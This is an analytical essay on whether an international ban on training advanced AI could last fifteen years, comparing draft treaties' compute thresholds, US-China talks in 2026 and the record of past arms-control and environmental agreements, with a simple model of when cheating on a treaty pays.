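# Could an international ban on AI development last fifteen years, and could it stop North Korea?

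## What a ban would prohibit and what it means for it to hold

An international ban on AI development is an agreement between states that prohibits training AI systems above a stated size or capability, and may also limit research. No such agreement exists, but several groups have drafted one, mostly in 2025. The drafts all aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit.

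For such a ban to last fifteen years, the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, would have to keep a burdensome agreement through three or four American presidential elections and probably a change of leader in Beijing. Even if they kept every promise to each other, a state that never joined might build the prohibited AI. North Korea is the natural test case because it built nuclear weapons despite being poor and isolated. The history of treaties bears mainly on whether the United States and China would keep the agreement. Whether a state outside it could build the prohibited AI depends much more on chips, electricity and the reach of foreign intelligence services.

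### Training, running and counting compute

A current AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A computer repeatedly gives the model data or tasks, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the parameters to answer a question or do a job without changing them. Developers usually follow the main training run with a shorter phase called post-training, which further improves the existing model.

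Compute means either the computing work needed to train or run an AI model or the hardware that does that work. The total work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP per second. AI chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts often state an amount of hardware in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used in data centres, that would give the same performance.

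A short calculation links chips to training runs. Take the peak speed of an H100 as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and suppose that training achieves 40% of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. One H100 working for a year then does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Both inputs are round assumptions. The peak depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers, and the share of the peak achieved depends on the skill of the engineers and the quality of the network between chips. For a cost estimate on a newer Nvidia chip, Scher and colleagues assumed a 50% share, which would raise the H100 figure to about 1.6 × 10²². An error of that size is small compared with the factor of 1,000 between the proposals' limits.

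On this conversion, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80 H100-years, equivalent to 80 chips running for a year or about 1,000 running for a month.

### What the proposals prohibit

MIRI's November 2025 agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP, roughly what a single H100 does in nine or ten months. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, which makes sense because a developer who starts from a finished model benefits from all the compute already used to train it.

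The treaty would also restrict research that could improve AI algorithms or make violations harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the arrangement. The two would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and would sanction those that refused. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They concede that advances in AI could weaken it, that the political will is missing, and that the United States would give up its technological lead, which is one reason a later president might want to leave.

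Other drafts set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found thresholds in four. Besides MIRI's, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table gives their limits, with conversions into H100s at the rates above.

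| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ FLOP (80 H100-years); 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (800 H100-years) | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP (80,000 H100-years) | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s); prohibition above 10¹⁹ (10,000 H100s) |
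| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP (80,000 H100-years) | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s); prohibition above 10²⁰ (100,000 H100s) |

The four proposals differ widely in what they would prohibit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's treaty would prohibit a repeat of that run, while Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal would allow it. Under the other two proposals, the run's size alone would not require a developer to get a licence.

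The hardware limits also apply to a cluster of chips before it has been used, and they restrict how fast a violator can train a model. Under *A Narrow Path*, the largest permitted cluster would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the limit on speed is in practice stricter than the limit on total compute. The largest cluster permitted under Aguirre's limits would reach the same total in less than ten months. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s amounts to two ordinary servers, which would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban is supposed to last fifteen years, so even one such cluster could reach that total while the ban is in force, and an owner of several might combine them to reach it sooner.

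A low threshold gives the treaty a margin of safety, because a cheat who slightly exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP has probably built nothing very dangerous. But it also increases the number of people who are able to cheat. Very few organisations can assemble 80,000 H100s for a year, while a university or a mid-sized company could assemble 80. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the cost of enforcement to rise for this reason as thresholds fall, and their analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not the consumer graphics cards that might also be used. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so negotiators can't set the limit there.

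The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026 subtitled *Plan A*, is close to these drafts in spirit but differs in content. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps advancing under negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production, and the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Because this managed delay has a planned end and gives the governments much more to share than members of a strict ban would have, evidence that Plan A could work is only partly evidence that a ban could.

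### Three tests of holding

A ban can "hold" in three senses, and the answer may differ for each. The weakest is legal survival, which means that the agreement is still in force after fifteen years, with the United States and China in it. A stricter sense is compliance, which means that no party has carried out a large prohibited project, openly or secretly. The third is prevention, which means that nobody, whether party to the agreement or not, has built the AI that the ban exists to prevent.

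Suppose that a ban like the one MIRI proposes enters into force in 2028, when training superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP. Over the next ten years, better methods, some published before the ban and others developed in secret, reduce this to 10²⁵ FLOP. Meanwhile, a state outside the agreement smuggles in 2,000 H100s. Those chips do about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so the state can finish the training run in five months. The United States and China are still members, neither has trained anything prohibited, and inspectors have found no violations at any declared data centre. The ban has passed the tests of legal survival and compliance, but it no longer prevents superintelligence, which was its purpose.

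The numbers in this example are invented, and the true requirement for superintelligence could be far higher or lower. But the drafters themselves worry about this mechanism. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would undermine a deal between the United States and China that lacked global enforcement, "likely in a couple of years". They base this on how far other developers trail the leaders today, and add that the time from today's frontier to superintelligence is unclear. The estimate also assumes that the other developers could keep buying chips, so it applies to an agreement that leaves outsiders unrestricted, which none of the serious drafts would do.

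A ban could also pass one test and fail another in other ways. A party that secretly ran a training project of 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed MIRI's limit a hundredfold, but the resulting model might still fall well short of superintelligence. If the United States withdrew in the fourteenth year, the ban would end in law, but there might be too little time left before the fifteenth for anyone to build what it had prohibited. The tests also differ in how easily an outsider can judge them. Anyone can look up whether a treaty is in force, but a secret project may stay secret for decades, so a ban can appear to pass the compliance test long after it has failed.

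All three tests count from the day a ban enters into force, so the probability that a ban lasts fifteen years is conditional on governments agreeing to one. The United States and China would be unlikely to sign a ban that required them to give up so much unless their leaders had become seriously frightened of AI, perhaps after an accident. A signed ban would therefore begin with much stronger support than any government gives the idea now, though that fear might not last.

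### Where diplomacy stands

By early December 2026 the United States and China had started to talk about AI safety but had announced no limit on training of any size. They agreed to launch a new round of talks at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By 24 September they had held a first session, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described alongside Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Later that week, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

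The September summit also led to an agreement to set up a channel for the two governments to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents warranted a call. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. A ban would require much more, including foreign monitoring of data centres.

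Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and Washington had not yet published its own readout when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* came out.

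The most specific result of the talks concerned weapons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if both countries kept to it, they could still train any AI systems they liked.

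Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Back at the White House on 20 November, he said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump's two statements are compatible if guardrails mean something like the incident channel, but much harder to reconcile if they mean inspectors and a ceiling on training.

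The US and China are also still in conflict over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Under a ban, the two governments would have to run chip controls together against third countries, after years in which the US has used them against China.

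US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* reported. The bill would be a US law, not an international treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

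Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A few days earlier, in remarks about the military balance in the Indo-Pacific, the Pentagon's head of policy, Elbridge Colby, described American strategy towards China as firm but open to a deal "of some kind", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

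## How long earlier bans on technologies lasted

An AI ban would have no close precedent, but governments have agreed before to give up or limit technologies they valued. Choosing cases without a rule can make treaties look either hopeless or dependable. A reasonable rule is to include agreements that took effect at least fifteen years ago and in which several states, or at least two great powers, banned or capped a technology with military or large commercial value.

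The rule leaves out agreements that limit how armies may use weapons they are free to own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities among such agreements that failed. An AI ban would apply much earlier, when someone tries to build the technology.

The table shows how ten well-known agreements that satisfy the rule did on the three tests of whether a ban held. The violations column includes violations discovered only later. The next column covers everyone, including states that never joined.

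| Agreement | In force from | In force at 15 years? | Known violation by a party within 15 years | Did anyone build or do the prohibited thing within 15 years? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (caps on warships) | 17 August 1923 | No | Yes: Japan and Italy built cruisers above the weight limit | Yes: after leaving, Japan began a battleship of nearly twice the permitted size | Ended 31 December 1936 |
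| Partial Test Ban Treaty (no nuclear tests except underground) | 10 October 1963 | Yes | Only fallout leaking from underground tests | Yes: China and France, which never joined, tested in the atmosphere | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (no new nuclear-armed states) | 5 March 1970 | Yes | Yes: Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium | Yes: India, a non-party, exploded a device in 1974 | In force |
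| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (caps on missile defences) | 3 October 1972 | Yes | Yes: the Soviet Union built a prohibited radar | No | Ended 13 June 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 26 March 1975 | Yes | Yes: the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme | Yes | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (no American or Soviet land-based missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range) | 1 June 1988 | Yes | None known | Yes: China, Pakistan and other non-parties built such missiles | Ended 2 August 2019 |
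| Montreal Protocol (phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | 1 January 1989 | Yes | Yes: Russia kept making them until 2000, past its 1996 deadline | Yes, on a shrinking scale | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 April 1997 | Yes | Yes: Libya hid shells filled with mustard gas | Yes: Syria, then a non-party, built up a stockpile | In force |
| Ottawa convention (no anti-personnel landmines) | 1 March 1999 | Yes | Yes: Yemeni troops laid mines in 2011 | Yes: several non-parties kept making them | In force; five members have left |
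| New START (caps on American and Russian nuclear weapons) | 5 February 2011 | Expired that day | Russia stopped inspections; no established breach of the caps | No | Expired 5 February 2026 |

### Results under the three tests

| Test | Agreements that passed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal survival | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| Compliance | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Prevention | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |

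The last column gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with each count. The calculation overstates the precision of these estimates because it treats the agreements as ten independent draws from one population. Half of them deal with nuclear weapons or their delivery, and Washington and Moscow negotiated three of them bilaterally, so one bad decade between the two can affect several cases. Ten cases can support the claim that treaties survive more often than they prevent what they prohibit, but they are too few to distinguish a 60% chance of survival from a 90% chance.

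Several scores also depend on judgement. New START expired on its fifteenth anniversary, and counting that as a pass would put legal survival at 90%. The compliance score is stricter than the test's definition, which concerns large prohibited projects. Overweight cruisers, Libya's leftover shells and mines around one Yemeni military camp were not large projects, and the other parties to the Montreal Protocol handled Russia's late phase-out through a negotiated plan. Disregarding those four violations would raise compliance to 70%. The other three, by the Soviet Union under two treaties and by Iraq under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are too serious to disregard.

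The result also depends on which agreements are counted. START I, the predecessor of New START, would satisfy the rule, and it expired on its fifteenth anniversary, in December 2009. Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in December 2007, about fifteen years after it took effect. The ban on permanently blinding lasers, which Scharre and Lamberth say has worked remarkably well to date, would add a clear success.

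No outside country could have defeated either of the two agreements that passed the prevention test, because only the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, could have built a nationwide missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s or exceeded New START's caps. The other treaties either had non-members capable of doing what the treaty prohibited or failed because of their own members.

Scharre and Lamberth list the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements, although some states violated them, because even partial restraint reduces harm. That standard is sensible for nerve gas or ozone-depleting chemicals, where halving production roughly halves the damage. It suits an AI ban less well, because one completed superintelligence might defeat the ban's purpose no matter how many other states complied.

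### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and was one of the three governments, with the United States and Britain, responsible for its official documents. A year later Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines but did much of its work for the military.

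Ken Alibek, first deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992. He said the agency had employed about 30,000 people and that its factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in a ten-month wartime run. Historians depend heavily on Alibek for such figures, and he may have exaggerated some of them. But American engineers later helped to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant, so it certainly existed and was built for large-scale production.

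The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter in 1980 but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, Matthew Meselson of Harvard, later led a team that found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory in the days before they fell ill.

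By then insiders had revealed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and US governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign visitors, and the US government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

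Pasechnik defected only five months before the convention's fifteenth anniversary in March 1990, and the public did not yet know what he had said. The convention was then in force with more than a hundred members, and the public evidence of violations was little more than one disputed outbreak. Evidence on other treaties also arrived late. Inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, six years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's fifteenth anniversary. The table's compliance column therefore shows the minimum extent of violations, and some of its better scores may get worse.

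The comparison with AI is imperfect because a large training run needs a building full of specialised chips, whereas an anthrax factory uses much the same equipment as a vaccine factory. MIRI's draft treaty would also provide the inspections that the biological convention lacks. The treaty's limits on research are closer to the Soviet case, because a few dozen people working on better algorithms would be easier to hide than Biopreparat was and could have equally respectable civilian jobs.

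### The illegal production of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol restricts nearly 100 chemicals, according to Common Dreams, and has ended more than 99% of their production and consumption. One of them, CFC-11, was a cheap agent for blowing insulating foam, and the protocol required all countries to stop making it for such uses by 2010. CFC-11 leaks out of old foam for decades, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily as the remaining stock shrank.

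In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Leakage from old foam could not easily explain the change. The team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Differences between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the mix of pollutants reaching an observatory in Hawaii, pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

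The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies said they used CFC-11. Separately, atmospheric scientists combined wind records with measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace the gas to its likely origin. In 2019 they reported that at least 40% to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

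China's government inspected foam companies, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some of those involved. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008 to 2012 level. There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered the production. Companies appear to have wanted a cheaper ingredient, and the government had good reason to stop them once the measurements embarrassed it.

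The violation began more than twenty years after the protocol took effect, so it does not change the table. Encouragingly, outsiders found prohibited production inside a large, closed country without entering it, and the country's government then ended it. But the first public report came about six years after the new emissions began, even though escaped CFC-11 eventually mixes into air that foreign scientists can sample. A training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, and six years would be more than enough time to complete one.

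The correction was also incomplete. Emissions of several other CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020, partly because the protocol lets manufacturers use them as ingredients for making other chemicals and some of the gas escapes. Exemptions in an AI ban, such as for medical research or running existing models, would make it similarly difficult to separate permitted from prohibited activity.

### The INF Treaty's three decades

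Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned both countries' land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Within three years of the treaty taking effect, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side let the other's inspectors visit bases and watch the gates of a missile factory around the clock. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each country then had to rely on its own satellites and spies.

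American intelligence officials believe that Russia began developing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729, around the mid-2000s. They say Russia fired it well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty would have allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft, and less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test alone looked like a violation, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile land-based missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied this, said the missile could not fly 500 km, and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that could in theory fire cruise missiles.

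The United States made its accusation public in 2014. Diplomacy failed, Russia deployed the missile, and in February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built a large arsenal of such missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a land-based cruise missile to a range the treaty had prohibited.

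The INF Treaty stayed in force for 31 years, one of the best results in the table for legal survival. It also passes on compliance at fifteen years, but perhaps only just, since by the American account the Russian programme began soon afterwards. If that account is right, Russia violated the treaty for more than a decade while it was still in force.

The treaty had never prohibited sea-launched or air-launched missiles, so both countries had kept the factories and engineers they needed to start again, which let the United States test a missile quickly. A state's "breakout time" is the arms-control term for how long it needs to build a prohibited weapon after deciding to do so. A ban that lets companies keep running existing AI models on large numbers of chips would also leave the United States and China with short breakout times, so they could start the prohibited training soon after the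 agreement ended.

Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He found no known major failure to detect violations in the strongest nuclear verification systems, among which he counts those of the INF Treaty and New START. Weaker systems, such as the early inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, although none of the weapons programmes involved produced a bomb before it was discovered or abandoned. Baker acknowledges that few attempts to cheat the strong systems are known, so their record is based on little evidence. The INF Treaty also collapsed even though the United States had detected the missile that violated it.

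### How the great-power agreements ended

Four of the ten agreements have ended: the Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. They are the only ones of the ten that limited the main arsenals of rival great powers. A ban agreed between the United States and China would resemble them more than the landmine convention, since it would restrict something that both governments consider central to their rivalry. The ABM and INF treaties were still in force at fifteen years, the Washington Naval Treaty had ended earlier, and New START expired exactly fifteen years after it took effect. These closest precedents suggest that the odds of a ban legally surviving fifteen years are nearer to even than to 80%, though four cases are an even poorer basis for a percentage than ten.

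Duration clauses seem to have affected how long treaties lasted. The Washington treaty, which capped the battleship fleets of five naval powers, would have continued past the end of 1936 if no member had given notice to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever completed. The ABM and INF treaties had no expiry date, and each lasted about thirty years.

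The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites for defending against missiles, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes its long life partly to supporters who served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. The treaty survived a flagrant violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not permit one. Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea, and the first interceptor was installed in Alaska two years later.

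New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Its initial term was ten years, and in 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the only extension its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said that both countries had stayed within the numerical limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

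Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year. Trump at first called this a good idea, but Moscow said it never received a formal answer. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) quotes him as later saying, "If it expires, it expires". He wanted an agreement that included China, which refused to take part. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that the two countries still had no replacement and were not discussing one. The treaty ended without anyone having to denounce it or accept the blame,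 and an AI ban with a fixed term could lapse just as easily if an American president did nothing.

The landmine convention remains in force, but several members have left it. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts that 122 countries signed it in 1997, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members bordering Russia began to reconsider. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. A Polish parliamentarian quoted in UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention to deploy its own production* argued that Ukraine had significantly delayed the Russians by using almost three million landmines at the start of the invasion. By October, Finland planned to acquire a million, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines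 threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026).

The convention does not let a state at war leave until the war is over. Ukraine's government believed its survival was at stake, and announced that it had suspended the convention instead. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts all say the convention does not allow suspension.

The convention is now over 27 years old and has kept most of its members. But Finland and Poland, which both joined in 2012, left before fifteen years had passed. A treaty can therefore last longer than a particular state stays bound by it. This matters most for a ban that depends on both the United States and China, because little of it would remain if either left.

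### Agreements that never took effect

A table of treaties leaves out failed negotiations. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Since the 1990s, diplomats have discussed a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, but they have not concluded one. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states usually compete in military technology without arms control.

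Agreements that take effect tend to be ones that states expected to find bearable. An anonymous referee raised this point about environmental treaties in the published review file for a paper by Böhmelt, *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*. The referee argued that countries choose which treaties to join and that negotiators set targets members can reach. The superpowers, for example, could accept the Partial Test Ban Treaty because it still allowed underground tests, and they conducted hundreds of them.

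The ten agreements in the table are almost useless for estimating the chance that governments will ever agree to a ban, because governments agreed to all ten. The bias is smaller when estimating the chance that a ban lasts once it is in force, because an AI ban would also have had to survive negotiation and ratification. Some bias remains because most of the ten required the great powers to give up weapons of doubtful military value, or left them a legal alternative. An AI ban signed in alarm might require much more, and members could come to regret it. But if leaders believed that superintelligence might kill them, they would have a stronger reason to comply than the signatories of most earlier treaties had. We can't tell from the historical record which effect would be larger.

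### Scientists' voluntary pauses

People often cite biologists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, as a hopeful precedent. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments because they feared that bacteria with new genes might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers around the world complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions. In 1976 the US government turned these precautions into formal guidelines for the research it funded.

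The pause succeeded, but it lasted only about seven months, and its organisers meant it to give them time to assess the risk. It depended on a small profession whose members knew one another and mostly relied on public grants. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of the technology, was founded in 1976, after the pause ended, so the scientists never had to maintain it against a large industry.

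Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and almost thirty years later nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Many countries prohibit human cloning, but no worldwide treaty does, and the UN's 2005 declaration against it is not binding. The restraint has held partly because cloning a person would be dangerous for the child and would bring a government or company very little benefit. Companies already earn billions from AI, so the cloning case is weak evidence of how long a ban on AI would last. Human cloning would also fail the selection rule, which requires a technology to have military or large commercial value.

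Voluntary restraint can also fail when one person ignores it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although his colleagues broadly agreed that nobody should do so yet. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading developer did so.

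### Whether treaties achieve their aims

There is more evidence on whether treaties change what states do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only trade and finance agreements consistently achieved their aims. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that security and environmental treaties had no measurable effect.

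The study seems to have drawn no formal published rebuttal, but there are good reasons not to apply its headline finding directly to an AI ban. It covers only treaties between more than two countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. Failing to measure an effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman concede that researchers have studied many treaties too little to tell. Comparing members with non-members is hard when states choose whether to join. A treaty looks more effective than it is if the countries that join would have behaved well anyway, and less effective than it is if they join because they have a serious problem.

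The findings on treaty design are more useful. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed to improve results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This doesn't necessarily contradict Baker, whose evidence favours strong inspection, because the transparency provisions in many multilateral treaties only require governments to report on themselves, which is very different from having foreign officers count missiles at a base. Inspection also has little effect unless somebody acts on what the inspectors find. The serious drafts of an AI ban include both inspections and penalties, which makes them more promising than treaties without enforcement.

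Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that persuasion and social pressure during negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation that follows. If that holds for AI, a ban might change behaviour most while the people who negotiated it are still in office. To last fifteen years, it would also have to bind leaders who took no part in the talks.

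## Why states stay in or leave arms control agreements

No court can force the United States or China to obey a treaty, so each would keep an AI ban only while its leaders preferred the ban to the alternatives. A state that no longer wants to comply can cheat in secret while the others hold back, or it can leave openly and race to develop AI. Political scientists treat this as a repeated bargain, in which a state chooses again every year whether to comply. If it cheats this year, it loses the other side's restraint in later years.

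### When cheating pays

Suppose a state is considering a secret project. Let R be the value it places on continued mutual restraint and G the value it places on completing the project, both measured against the open race that would follow if the ban collapsed. Let q be the probability that the state finishes before others discover and stop the project, and k the project's cost. If the ban ends either way, the state does best to comply as long as

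R ≥ qG − k.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version of this condition. In their model, a state decides in each period whether to arm, and its rival can reward it for not arming.

The probability q that a project finishes before other states stop it depends on breakout time and on how quickly those states react. Suppose inspectors and spies have the same chance of catching the project each month, and other states take D months on average to find and stop it. A project that needs B months then finishes in time with probability q = e^(−B/D), where e is about 2.72. If finishing is worth five times as much as continued restraint, and the cost is negligible, a state does better on average by cheating whenever q exceeds 20%.

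| Breakout time | Stopped after 3 months on average | Stopped after 6 months on average | Stopped after 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 37% (cheating pays) | 61% (cheating pays) |
| 12 months | 2% | 14% | 37% (cheating pays) |
| 24 months | Under 0.1% | 2% | 14% |

Deterrence depends on the ratio of detection time to project time, rather than on either alone. Inspectors who need a year to detect a project can deter one that takes two years, but not if better algorithms shorten it to one. A tenfold increase in the value of finishing, from five times the value of restraint to fifty, would require other states to react only about 2.4 times as fast.

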